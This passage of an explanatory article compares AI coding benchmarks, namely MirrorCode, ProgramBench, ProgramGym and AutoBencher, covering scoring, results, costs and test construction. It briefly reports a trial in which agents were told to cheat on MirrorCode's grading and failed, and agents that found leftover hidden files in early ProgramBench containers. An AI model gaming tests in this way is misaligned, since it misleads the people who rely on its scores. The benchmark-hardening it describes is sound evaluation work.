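The scoring software then runs the agent's program on the tests and records its standard output (stdout), which carries normal results, and its standard error (stderr), which usually carries warnings and error messages. Both must match the reference program's output exactly, so an extra space or a differently worded error message fails the test.

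The comparison runs outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent can't alter the result. In a separate trial, Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current scaffold.

A task counts as solved only if the agent's program passes every test, including the held-out ones. According to Epoch AI, the best AI-written versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. They failed one unusual case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations, so they don't count as solutions, although Epoch AI calls them near-perfect.

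A large number of tests makes this rule very demanding. If a program had a chance *q* of passing each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing all *n* would be *q*ⁿ. With 2,001 tests and *q* = 99.9%, that is only about 14%. An even chance of passing them all would require *q* to be about 99.97%. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty because real tests are related, and one bug often causes many failures. But it does show why a program that passes almost every test may still be some way from a solution.

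Epoch AI's strict rule separates the models better than the average share of tests passed would. According to The Decoder, even models that fail to rebuild a program typically pass 90% or more of its tests, so average scores would be bunched near the top. However, under the strict rule, a program with one minor fault scores the same as one that barely works.

The agent also gets no extra credit for writing a program that is faster than the original or easy for another programmer to understand, though both matter to people who use or maintain software. But exact comparison doesn't need a person or an AI model to judge the result, and the same output always gets the same result.

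### Two configurations

Epoch AI uses different settings for its public leaderboard than for the experiments in the MirrorCode paper.

| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | All 25 | The 15 Medium and Large ones |
| Languages | All six for Small and Medium programs | Two per program, generally Go and Ada |
| Token budget per attempt | 1 billion, except for Large programs | 10 billion |
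| Time limit | None | 7 days |

The leaderboard includes two of the three private programs, one Medium and one Large. A model gets three attempts per task, which makes six per program. Its score is the average solve rate across the 15 programs. A model that always succeeded in Go and never in Ada would therefore score about 50%, and no single program can change a score by more than 6.7 percentage points.

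Epoch AI cautions that scores from the two configurations are not directly comparable. The leaderboard leaves out the Small programs, and this would lower the score of any model that can already rebuild them reliably. The larger token budget would raise scores. The same model could therefore score quite differently in the two configurations.

The time limit can also affect results. The leaderboard allows seven days, so the attempt that ran for 19 days would have had to stop early. Seven days is still plenty for many of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, finished its near-perfect version of gotree in 14 hours.

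### Automatic and manual steps

An attempt at a MirrorCode task can run from start to finish without human help, but adding a program to the benchmark took considerable manual work.

| Step | Manual or automatic |
|---|---|
| Suggesting target programs | People, with further ideas from AI models |
| Choosing the targets and checking that they make fair tasks | Manual |
| Building the scaffold and the sandboxes | Manual, with AI help on the coding |
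| Finding test inputs | Mixed: existing test suites, real data and AI-assisted generation |
| Producing the right outputs | Automatic, by running the reference program |
| Rebuilding the program | Automatic, by the agent being tested |
| Running the result and comparing its output | Automatic |

Adamczewski said on the Epoch AI podcast that three full-time engineers would have added target programs and set up the infrastructure much faster. New programs can now reuse that infrastructure, but someone would still have to choose a 26th program, prepare its tests and check that the task is fair. Adding another test for gotree, which already has 2,001, takes only one more input.

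## What AI systems achieved on MirrorCode

Epoch AI published preliminary MirrorCode results in April 2026 and launched the full benchmark in June. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 32%, according to The Decoder.

Opus's score of 56% is equivalent to always rebuilding 14 of the 25 target programs and never the other 11. The scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini are equivalent to 11 and 8 programs. Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 is worth about three programs, and a different choice of 25 programs could easily have changed it. The choice of programs may give each score a standard error as large as 10 percentage points. The comparison between models is more reliable than this figure suggests, because they all attempted the same programs, but a 12-point gap is still weak evidence that Opus is generally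 better at such work. The 24-point gap between Opus and Gemini is stronger evidence.

The results look better if one asks how many programs any model managed to rebuild at least once. Clark quotes these counts from the MirrorCode paper:

| Best result in any attempt | Target programs |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 17 |
| Passed more than 99% of tests, but never all | 4 |
| Never reached 99% | 4 |

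Across all models and languages, at least one attempt succeeded on 17 programs, or 68% of the set, well above Opus's 56%. Repeated attempts raise this figure. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once in 18 independent attempts. The 68% therefore shows what was possible in June 2026, while the solve rate shows what a user could have expected from a single attempt.

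### How much the small programs contribute

Ten of the 25 programs are Small. If every program counts equally, a model that rebuilt these ten every time but no others would score 40%. Opus scored 56%, so it must have had some success with the Medium and Large programs. Even if it always rebuilt the Small ones, it needed the equivalent of four of the other 15 programs, or 27% of them, to reach its score. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 needed the equivalent of only one.

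Gemini scored 32%, below the 40% it would have earned by succeeding at every attempt on the Small programs, so it must have failed some of them. The Decoder's report that all tested models reliably rebuild small programs such as uuid and parseqsv may be true of those two, but it can't be true of every one of the ten Small programs.

The paper also says that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Small programs alone could account for that score. The newer models also rebuilt programs that were too large for the older ones, so the rise from 30% to 56% somewhat understates the change.

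A reader who commented on Epoch AI's launch announcement argued that most of the target programs are collections of standard functions with little overall structure, so an agent can divide the work into small pieces that each resemble many examples in its training data. The reader added that the best model reached only 56% under these ideal conditions, and that the simplest tasks accounted for much of that.

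The second point is correct, as the arithmetic above shows. The first point probably describes some targets well. An agent can write many of gotree's 40 or more commands separately once it has code for reading and storing a tree. The first point is less convincing for interpreters, whose parts depend on one another. For example, a mistake in how an interpreter handles variables can spoil the output of almost any program it runs.

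### The gotree result

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, the toolkit for evolutionary trees written in about 16,000 lines of Go, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI assistance would need between 2 and 17 weeks, though this is the developers' own estimate. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times as long as Opus took.

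The difference in cost is larger. In Heiner's example of what coding tasks cost to create, an engineer earned $250 an hour. At that rate, two weeks of work would cost $20,000 and 17 weeks $170,000, while the whole Opus run cost $251. That figure doesn't include failed attempts or the work of preparing the tests, and a client without an existing program to copy would also have to pay someone to decide what the new one should do.

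AI systems have rebuilt gotree more than once. According to the passages Clark quotes, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt it in several programming languages, for $100 to $400. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already rebuilt it by April.

None of these attempts strictly solved the task, since even the best versions passed only 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect because they cover essentially everything the task asks for. A biologist would notice a difference from the original only in one unusual case with date annotations.

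This seems a fair description, but it means that the most prominent success on MirrorCode doesn't count towards Opus's 56%. Gotree must be one of the eight programs that no model ever rebuilt perfectly, and one of the four for which the best attempt passed more than 99% of tests. The best versions all stopped at the same number. If they all failed the same test, it's probably because the behaviour is hard to discover from the documentation and the visible tests, since careless mistakes would probably have turned up in different places.

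### Did any model rebuild Pkl?

Pkl, Apple's configuration language, was the hardest task in the preliminary results that Epoch AI and METR published on 10 April 2026. It is about four times as long as gotree by Clark's count. Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), a newsletter issue that reproduces their summary, says that Opus 4.6 reached its token limit before rebuilding Pkl. But agents were still making progress on the harder tasks at that point, and the developers thought that Opus 4.6 would "plausibly" succeed with a higher limit.

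Accounts of later results conflict. Clark quotes the June paper as saying that models had rebuilt programs larger than gotree, and that "Opus 4.7 reimplemented pkl". The Decoder, which shows a chart of solve rates by model and program, reports that no model solved any Large tasks.

Both accounts can be right if the paper uses "reimplemented" for near-perfect results as well as perfect ones. It does so for gotree, which it also calls successfully reimplemented although no version passed every test. Three other programs had a best attempt above 99% but no perfect one, and Pkl may be among them. Epoch AI may also not class Pkl as Large, but this is less likely because the program has at least 61,000 lines.

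The evidence therefore supports the claim that Opus 4.7 produced a largely working version of Pkl. It doesn't establish that this version passed every test, so Pkl isn't proof that AI systems had fully solved a Large MirrorCode task by June 2026.

The change since April is also hard to interpret. The newer model may have been better, but Large programs also had a different budget in the paper from the billion tokens set for the others. If Pkl was a Large program, Opus 4.7 may have succeeded partly because it could work for longer, which the developers had predicted would help Opus 4.6.

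### The programs that resisted most

Models had the most trouble with ruff, which checks Python code for likely mistakes and rewrites it in a standard layout. They also had particular trouble with giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, a library for checking whether an email really comes from its stated sender. Clark takes all three examples from the paper. They are probably among the four programs for which no attempt reached 99%.

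One possible reason is that a tool like ruff applies a long list of separate rules, each with its own exceptions and warning text. An agent has to find every rule the task covers and try it on enough pieces of code to learn when it applies. If it misses a rule, it fails every test of that rule. Layout is also difficult, because a program that breaks a long line one word later than the original tool fails the test even though the code it produces is perfectly usable.

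Rebuilding mathematics software poses a similar problem because one answer can take many forms. For example, *x*(*x* + 1) and *x*² + *x* are equal, but MirrorCode accepts only the form that the reference program prints. An agent rebuilding giac_subset therefore has to do the mathematics correctly and also arrange and simplify the result as the original does, which the documentation may not describe.

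Email authentication relies on digital signatures, which use cryptography to show that nobody has altered a message. One wrong character in the signed text makes a genuine signature fail the check. Programmers normally use an existing library for this, but a MirrorCode agent may have to write the cryptography itself.

If these explanations are right, a program's difficulty depends on its size, how many unrelated details the agent must discover, and how much damage a small error does. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain which programs the models could rebuild, since they failed on some that Epoch AI's screening suggested they had memorised.

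### What long attempts cost

The longest attempt that Epoch AI has publicised ran for 19 days on one of the largest tasks, without human intervention, and cost $2,600. Many reports of MirrorCode lead with this attempt, but its length shows only that an agent can keep working for that long. If The Decoder is right that no model solved a Large task, the attempt probably failed.

The 19-day attempt lasted about 33 times as long as Opus's work on gotree and cost about 10 times as much, or less than $6 an hour compared with $18. Prices differ between models, and an agent spends some of its time waiting for code to run, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much work the model did. Cost is a little more informative. The attempt cost $2,600, which would pay an engineer for just over ten hours at $250 an hour, while Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs would take a human weeks to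 months. A successful attempt at this price would therefore be cheap by comparison, and might still be cheap after several failed ones.

Newer models are not consistently cheaper to run. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1. The cost of an attempt is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. A company can cut its price without making the model more efficient, so these ratios don't show whether the newer models need fewer steps to write the same program.

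The cost ratios also don't account for how often an attempt succeeds, and someone who needs a working program should care more about cost per success than cost per attempt. As an illustration, suppose that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 each solved 30% of tasks, the figure for leading models a year earlier, and that the cost ratios apply to every attempt. Each solved task would cost about twice as much with GPT-5.5, which solved 44%, as with GPT-5, because the higher success rate offsets part of the higher cost per attempt. With Opus 4.7, which solved 56%, each solved task would cost less than a fifth of what it cost with Opus 4.1.

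A model can also cost more to run because it succeeds at harder tasks. If an older model gives up early on a program it can't rebuild, its failed attempts will cost less than the successful attempts of a newer model that keeps going until the program works.

### Passing most tests without solving the task

Failed attempts typically pass at least 90% of the tests but can still be far from success. A version of gotree that passed exactly 90% would fail 200 tests, while the near-perfect versions fail one.

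The same percentage can also describe very different programs. Suppose a toolkit has 40 commands with 50 tests each. An agent that rebuilt 36 commands perfectly and left out the other four would pass 90% of the tests. So would an agent whose version of every command failed 5 of its 50 tests. A user who didn't need the missing commands might be happy with the first program, but the second would be hard to trust because any command might give a wrong result.

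Some of the 90% may also come from tests that the agent could see while it worked. On average, 34% of the tests are held out. At that share, an agent that passed every visible test and 90% overall would have failed about 29% of the held-out ones, even though its program looked finished in its own checks. An agent that stopped with some visible tests still failing would have evidence that its program was incomplete.

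In the paper, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one attempt that passed every test. If the pass mark were 99%, that number would be 21. On the four extra programs, which include gotree, the models had nearly succeeded but missed a few rare cases. Small error rates add up when a program must pass every one of hundreds or thousands of tests, so some gap between the two measures is unavoidable.

But the rule can't explain the failures on the remaining four programs. Even the best attempt at each failed more than 1% of the tests, which would be more than 20 failures on a test set as large as gotree's. A low enough pass mark would hide that difference. At 90%, most failed attempts would count as successes, and MirrorCode would already be close to saturation.

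In mid-2026, the models could usually reproduce a program's common behaviour, and most of their failures were in completing the rest. How much these failures matter depends on what the program is for. A program that handles 99% of cases may be good enough for exploring data, where a person looks at the results, but it would be unacceptable for checking emails, where an attacker can look for the cases it gets wrong.

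### Later models and the leaderboard

The June results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, so they don't measure what the best systems of late 2026 can do. Epoch AI tests newer models for its regularly updated public leaderboard, using high reasoning effort if the developer offers that setting.

Leaderboard scores can't be compared directly with the 56% Opus 4.7 scored in June, mainly because the leaderboard leaves out the ten Small programs. If Opus 4.7 had always succeeded on those ten, its 56% on the full set would mean only 27% on the other 15. A newer model that scored 50% on the leaderboard would then be considerably better than Opus 4.7, despite its lower score.

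The leaderboard's larger token budget has the opposite effect, and its languages differ too. Measuring progress since June requires comparing a new model's score with Opus 4.7's score on the leaderboard, where both models had the same programs, languages and budget.

In July, Clark called the benchmark hard but "perhaps a little too easy". By then, 17 programs had been rebuilt perfectly at least once. A later model that could always rebuild those 17 would score 68% on the full set, and could improve further only by solving the other eight. The best versions of one of these, gotree, failed only one test.

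## Building program-reimplementation tasks automatically

Two other projects from 2026 use AI agents to do most of the manual work that MirrorCode requires for each new program. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released ProgramBench, with 200 tasks, in May. Yang and colleagues released ProgramGym, with 1,648 tasks for training agents, in October. In both, as in MirrorCode, the agents attempting the tasks have to reimplement a program.

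### From a repository to a task

ProgramBench starts from repositories, which are folders of source code that programmers publish on the website GitHub. A repository qualifies if its code compiles into a program that runs on its own. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 then does three jobs:

1. It compiles the program and records the commands that worked.
2. It writes the tests.
3. It strips out the source code and anything else that reveals how the program works, leaving the documentation.

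The builders capped each job at $3, so model use costs at most $9 per task. In Heiner's example, a coding task written by an engineer cost $15,000. The $9 doesn't include the researchers' time or the repositories that didn't work out, but the gap is still large.

At first, the agent building a task compiled the program and deleted its source code in the same container (a closed-off software environment). It often missed hidden files and caches, which agents attempting the task then found. The builders now copy only the finished program and its documentation into a fresh container, where the agent attempting the task may run the program file but not read it.

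People still had to exclude programs that need the internet, such as a chess client for playing on lichess.org, and review all 200 tasks for features that a user couldn't discover. The programs in the finished set range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. The largest include the media converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

### Agent-driven fuzzing

Fuzzing is an old way of testing software, in which one program feeds another many random or damaged inputs to see whether any cause a crash. In agent-driven fuzzing, an AI agent chooses the inputs. ProgramBench's agent reads the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, runs the program in many ways, and turns what it observes into tests.

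One of its tests, for the database program DuckDB, loads a table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200, then queries it for the names with values above 150. The output must contain "Bob" and not "Alice".

The number of tests an agent writes depends heavily on its instructions. According to *ProgramBench*, an agent that had to write all the tests in one go produced 28 per program on average. With six separate prompts, each for one area such as help text or configuration, it produced 52. The method used for the benchmark shows the agent which parts of the source code its tests haven't reached yet, and the agent keeps writing tests for those parts. This produced a median of 750. The whole benchmark has 248,853 tests. Agents wrote about four fifths of them, and the rest come from the projects' own test suites.

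### What coverage measures

The usual measure of how much of a program its tests reach is line coverage:

coverage = lines that ran at least once ÷ all lines that could run.

To measure how much of the program's code the tests cover, the builders compile a version that records each line as it runs, then run all the tests on it. They count only the project's own code, not the libraries it uses.

In a sample of 100 programs, the agents' tests covered 79.7% of the lines on average, while the developers' own tests covered 56.8%. This comparison is loose because many developers mainly write unit tests. *ProgramBench* also compares coverage on twelve of the harder programs whose developers had written tests that run the program from outside, as the benchmark does. On these, the developers' tests averaged 66.1%. The paper's text gives 62.2% for the agents' tests, but the twelve figures in its table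 average 64.5%. The agents matched or beat the developers on six programs and fell more than 10 points short on four, including FFmpeg. Their largest shortfall was on the typesetting program typst, where their tests covered 65.7% and the developers' covered 85.1%.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests detect mistakes. A test that runs a program and checks only that it doesn't crash may cover many lines, but almost any program would pass it. The builders therefore ran the tests on a trivially wrong dummy program. On average, the dummy passed 18.5% of a task's tests. After the builders added automatic rules against weak checks, it passed 3.7%, and they deleted the tests it still passed. The stricter tests lowered four models' scores by 20 to 30 percentage points but didn't change their ranking.

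Some weak tests survived. The rules flag any search for text shorter than 15 characters, such as "Bob". The agent is supposed to revise a flagged test, but the builders delete it only if the original program fails it or the dummy passes it. A database that ignored the query and always returned the last row would pass the DuckDB test. MirrorCode avoids this problem by comparing the complete output.

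### ProgramGym's pipeline

Yang and colleagues automated the selection of programs as well. Their pipeline has five stages:

1. It searches GitHub for repositories in C, C++, Go or Rust that at least 200 users have starred. It discards duplicates, projects without a stated licence and projects that existing coding benchmarks already use, and keeps only those with a recognised build file.
2. An agent compiles each program.
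3. A second agent divides the source code into modules, each responsible for one function of the program.
4. For each module, a separate agent writes tests.
5. The pipeline merges the tests, checks them again and removes the faulty ones.

In the second stage, the agent writes two scripts. One downloads the compiler and libraries, and the other compiles the program without internet access. If the second script works, the container has everything needed to compile the program. If either script fails, the pipeline sends the agent the error log with a suggested fix, and the agent has up to four attempts. In one case, compilation stopped because the image library OpenEXR was missing. The agent found the cause in the log, added the library to the download script and succeeded on the next attempt.

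The number of modules depends on a size score that ProgramBench also uses:

*ξ* = log₁₀(*ℓ*) + log₁₀(1 + *r*) − 2.

Here *ℓ* is the number of lines of code and *r* is the number of libraries the program needs to run. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 10 count as 10. A program is easy if it scores below 2, medium if it scores at least 2 but below 4, and hard if it scores 4 or more. The pipeline divides easy programs into up to four modules, medium ones into up to six, and hard ones into up to eight. A program as long as gotree (16,000 lines) that needs 10 libraries would score 4.2 + 1.0 − 2 = 3.2, which makes it medium.

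The agents that write the tests work in rounds. In each round, an agent repairs its faulty tests and then receives a list of source lines that no test has reached. It can only test the program from outside, so it also needs the command that leads to those lines. The pipeline finds this command by tracing function calls backwards through the code.

The first tests for one module of COLMAP, which builds 3D models from photographs, all passed but covered only 29.9% of the code. The pipeline pointed the agent to ply.cc, where 375 lines had never run. The agent found a single .ply input that ran most of them, raising the module's coverage to 42.9%. An agent stops when its module reaches 80%, when progress stalls, or after 5 to 20 rounds, depending on the program's size.

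### Four checks on every test

ProgramGym keeps a test only if it passes four checks. Let *B* be the original program and *D* a dummy that prints nothing useful. A test *t* stays if

- *t*(*B*) = pass,
- two separate runs of *t* on *B* give the same result,
- *t*(*D*) = fail, and
- an automatic rule checker finds no serious weakness in *t*.

The invented command uppath, which prints the folder that contains a file or folder, can illustrate what each check removes.

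| Check | A test that it would remove |
|---|---|
| Passes on the original | Expects `home/ana/photos` for the path `home/ana/photos/`, although uppath prints `home/ana` |
| Repeats consistently | Picks one of two paths at random but always expects `home/ana` |
| Rejects a dummy | Checks only that `uppath notes.txt` runs without an error |
| Has strong enough assertions | Checks only that the output for `home/ana/notes.txt` is eight characters long |

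The dummy check alone wouldn't remove the last test, because a program that prints nothing fails it. But a program that wrongly printed `home/ben` would pass, so passing the test is weak evidence that uppath works. The rule checker uses 37 rules to look for such tests. Some rules only produce a warning, including the one against searching for short pieces of text, so a test that only searched the output for "home" could stay.

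After these checks, Yang and colleagues had 665,512 tests, an average of 404 per program. Agents wrote 98.5% of them from scratch. Average coverage was 73.0%, somewhat lower than ProgramBench's.

### Where the candidates dropped out

The search began with 41,833 repositories.

| Stage | Repositories left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub search | 41,833 | |
| Checks on licence, duplicates and use in benchmarks | 35,710 | 6,123 |
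| Search for a build file | 30,459 | 5,251 |
| Finished tasks | 1,648 | 28,811 |

Only 5.4% of the 30,459 candidates became tasks. Yang and colleagues say many programs were unsuitable because they didn't compile on Linux, needed a screen or took more than an hour to compile. They also left some candidates unprocessed because processing the whole pool would have exceeded the budget. They don't report how many candidates they tried or how many failed for each reason, so the pipeline's success rate could be far higher than 5.4%.

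Automation has replaced most of the human work of building tasks, but a finished task still took 83 million tokens on average, mostly for writing tests. At that rate, all 30,459 candidates would need about 2.5 trillion tokens.

The finished tasks are also mostly small. ProgramGym has 1,492 easy programs, 151 medium and 5 hard, while ProgramBench has 28, 143 and 29. Yang and colleagues say they intended this, because training needs successful attempts and agents hardly ever succeed on very hard tasks. Training on these tasks raised one model's ProgramBench score. But a set with five hard programs would be much less useful for testing the strongest systems than its size suggests.

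### Opposite results on similar tasks

When ProgramBench came out, none of the nine models tested had fully solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs, or 3% of tasks. A month later, the same model solved 56% of MirrorCode's tasks, and models reliably rebuilt some of that benchmark's small programs.

Before the full MirrorCode benchmark was released, one of its developers pointed out the conflict in a public online discussion of ProgramBench. The older Opus 4.6, the developer noted, had already rebuilt almost every MirrorCode program up to gotree's size. The developer suspected that ProgramBench's builders hadn't got the best performance from the models, that their tasks were unfair or impossible, or both. The developer also said that MirrorCode's team had done a lot of manual quality control, which would have taken huge resources for 200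 programs.

The two benchmarks differ in several ways that could matter.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
| Selection | People chose programs and checked that the tasks were fair | Any suitable program, with a later audit |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Limits per attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours, no cost limit |
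| Spending by Claude Opus 4.7 | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per task on average |
| Programming language | Prescribed | The agent's choice |

Both benchmarks require every test to pass, so the strict pass rule can't explain the conflict. Failed attempts on MirrorCode typically pass 90% or more of the tests. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 averaged 51%, and the median attempt across all nine models passed only 32%. An explanation therefore has to cover both why agents never quite finish a task and why most of them don't come close.

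### Scores by October 2026

Newer results haven't removed the conflict. Yang and colleagues compared several models and scaffolds on ProgramBench, including their own scaffold, Program-Agent.

| Model | Scaffold | Tests passed | Tasks with at least 95% passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | mini-SWE-agent | 50.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 53.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
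| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Claude Code | 57.7% | 4.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Program-Agent | 59.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 34.9% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Program-Agent | 55.7% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The 0.5% is one program out of 200, so it shows little more than that at least one task is possible. The highest flagship score in the comparison was 55.1%. Nine of the eleven flagship scores closely match those of the models tested at launch, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best systems of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

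### Did the agents stop too early?

When ProgramBench launched, agents submitted their programs voluntarily in 98.1% of attempts, and only one of the 1,800 attempts reached the 1,000-step limit. *ProgramBench* takes this as a sign that its limits didn't hold the models back. But Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times as much on gotree in MirrorCode as on an average ProgramBench task, so it seems more likely that agents gave up long before they had done all they could.

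The lack of visible tests probably explains much of this. An agent on ProgramBench has to write its own tests, and if it misses a case, it gets no signal that its program is unfinished.

Program-Agent partly makes up for the missing tests. It first records how the original program behaves, then alternates between writing code and reviewing it, with a fresh session for each stage. The reviewer runs the original and the new program side by side and lists the differences for the next round. With five rounds of coding, this raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 21 percentage points, putting that fairly small model above Opus 4.7 running in a simple scaffold. DeepSeek's model gained only 1.3 points, so the benefit depends on the model.

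The scaffold used at launch, mini-SWE-agent, does little more than pass the model's commands to the computer. The benchmark's builders chose it so that no model would have an unfair advantage, which is reasonable for ranking models but not for measuring their best performance. Scaffolds also affect scores on similar tasks. In *RepoMod-Bench*, GPT-5.2 passed 30.4% of the tests with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 43.0% with OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

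Spending more doesn't always improve scores. At launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much per task as Opus 4.7 and scored slightly lower. To study where extra money is best spent, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, had a lead agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol delegate work on ProgramBench to other agents. The teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much.

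The most efficient teams used the extra agents only to explore the original program before the lead agent wrote any code. They scored as well as teams that also split up the coding and checking, at half the cost. Using extra agents for coding improved scores less per dollar, and when those agents ran on a cheaper model, the team did worse than Sol alone. This suggests that on ProgramBench, finding out what the program does is a bigger obstacle than writing the code, which fits the argument about visible tests.

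None of these experiments isolates the effect of the tests themselves. An experiment could do so by showing agents two thirds of ProgramBench's tests and measuring how much their scores rise.

### Are the programs simply larger?

A participant in the online discussion argued that the results don't conflict, because ProgramBench consists of very complex C programs while MirrorCode's are mostly routine. The MirrorCode developer replied that FFmpeg, SQLite and PHP are the hardest of ProgramBench's 200 programs, and that models had failed to solve even the easiest.

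The developer is right about this. ProgramBench's median program has roughly half as many lines as gotree, and much of the set is in Go or Rust. Size affects scores within the benchmark. Opus 4.7 passed 74% of the tests on easy programs, 52% on medium ones and 25% on hard ones. But size can't explain why it solved none of the 28 easy programs, some of which have only a few hundred lines.

### Behaviour that documentation doesn't reveal

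The agent that writes ProgramBench's tests can read the source code and is instructed to keep looking for lines that no test has reached, so it is likely to find rare cases, such as an error message that appears only when two particular options are used on an empty file. The agent that rebuilds the program has to find the same cases without reading the source code. Several people in the discussion considered this hopeless. One had downloaded the FFmpeg task and reported that its documentation was little more than a note saying that the manual is online, which the agent can't access.

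*ProgramBench* defends the tasks by arguing that the original program is a complete specification. An agent can get any result that a test expects by running the same command. An audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation or help text. The builders also rejected MirrorCode's approach of having people decide which behaviour is reasonable to ask for, because they had found such decisions too subjective and too slow for a large benchmark. For example, whether the eighth decimal place matters depends on what the program is for.

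This shows that the tasks are possible in principle, but not that anyone could solve them with reasonable effort. An agent may know every option and still not know which combinations behave unusually. Twenty on/off options have more than a million combinations, while Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls per task. The builders accept that some tests may target hard-to-find cases and consider this part of the difficulty.

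A single case of this kind is enough to prevent a full solution. This happened with gotree, even though people had vetted the task and the agent could see most of the tests. ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per program, many of them written specifically to reach unusual code, and nobody has screened them for how hard the behaviour is to discover. Many of its tasks probably contain at least one such test. That could explain why solve rates are close to zero, but it can't explain why agents fail about half of the tests. Those failures more likely come from agents stopping early.

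*RepoMod-Bench*, from the company Modelcode AI, has 21 translation tasks in which the tests stay hidden but the agent has the source code, so it has much less to discover. Four combinations of scaffold and model passed an average of 91.3% of the tests for projects under 10,000 lines, and 15.3% for those over 50,000. The first figure suggests that hidden tests are a much smaller problem when the agent can read the code, though it is based on only three projects, one of which has 14 lines. The second shows that large programs remain difficult even when the agent has the source code, at least for the models of late 2025.

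RepoZero instead gives the agent a specification of a library's public functions and requires it to rebuild the library so that its outputs match the original's. The strongest agents passed between 30% and 55%.

The most direct test of ProgramBench's fairness would be to have programmers attempt some of its easy tasks. Its builders ran no such study, and only estimate that an average task would take a person or a team days, if not weeks or months. People disagree about how hard even simple programs are to reimplement. In the online discussion, one participant thought that most second-year computer science students should be able to write cal, a small calendar program in MirrorCode. The MirrorCode developer was willing to bet that an average student couldn't pass all 1,365 of its tests in three days.

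## Tasks written by AI models, and benchmarks that extend themselves

ProgramBench and ProgramGym need an existing program to supply the right outputs. In subjects without one, such as history or mathematics, an AI model can write both the problem and its answer, which also lets a benchmark keep adding tasks. If the builders show the model how AI systems did on its earlier tasks, it can write new ones that target what those systems did poorly on.

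### The self-extension loop

Most such benchmarks follow roughly the same procedure, in which an author model writes the tasks:

```
archive = a few starting tasks and their results
repeat until the budget runs out:
    task, key = author model proposes a task, given the archive
    if the checker finds the task or key invalid:
        note the reason in the archive and start again
    if the task is too similar to one in the archive:
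        start again
    results = the tested systems attempt the task
    add the task and its results to the archive
    if the results are useful:
        add the task to the benchmark
```

Suppose the tested systems answer 90% of questions about the Second World War correctly, 93% about the Industrial Revolution and 70% about the history of science. The author model receives these figures and proposes more topics like the history of science.

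Builders have to decide which generated tasks are useful. They may want tasks that most systems fail, tasks that separate strong systems from weak ones, or tasks unlike any in the archive. This choice affects the scores, because today's systems will score low on a benchmark that keeps only the tasks they fail.

### Two early versions

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, treated benchmark writing as an optimisation problem. Their author model, GPT-4, searched for a topic that maximised

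novelty + *β*₁ × difficulty + *β*₂ × separability,

with *β*₁ = 1 and *β*₂ = 10. Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Novelty is high if the models rank differently than their results on older benchmarks would predict. If three models scored 50%, 60% and 70%, for example, difficulty would be 0.30 and separability about 0.067.

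The topic also had to be important, which in history, economics and science meant having a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views. GPT-4 proposed five topics in each of eight rounds and wrote 50 questions on each topic, at a total cost of about $15. It wrote the questions and answers from Wikipedia articles that the tested models couldn't access. In mathematics, it wrote Python code to compute the answers, while the tested models couldn't use Python.

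The best model's error rate on history questions was 10% for the existing human-written set and 44% for AutoBencher's. Much of the increase came from using feedback from earlier rounds, since the error rate was only 26% without it. Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average in economics but 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production. A search through 40 topics will turn up some odd rankings by chance, but AutoBencher partly guards against this by then writing a larger set of questions on the topic it chooses. Li and colleagues say that the improvements hold in every subject, but their own table shows the opposite for questions in other languages, where the best model's error rate was 61% on the human-written set and 11% on AutoBencher's.

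Human reviewers found errors in about 5% of the questions and answers, from 3% in mathematics and economics to 7.2% in science. They considered the questions about as important as those in MMLU, a popular set of exam questions on academic subjects.

AutoBencher looks for weaknesses within a chosen subject area. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) aims for breadth instead. A "scientist" model proposes tasks of any kind, and a "subject" model attempts them. The scientist model compares each proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and keeps it only if it is interestingly new.

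With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 tasks in 25 broad groups, from logic riddles to legal interpretation, at about $0.10 per task. At the end, about one in five proposals was still new enough to keep. GPT-4o solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat".

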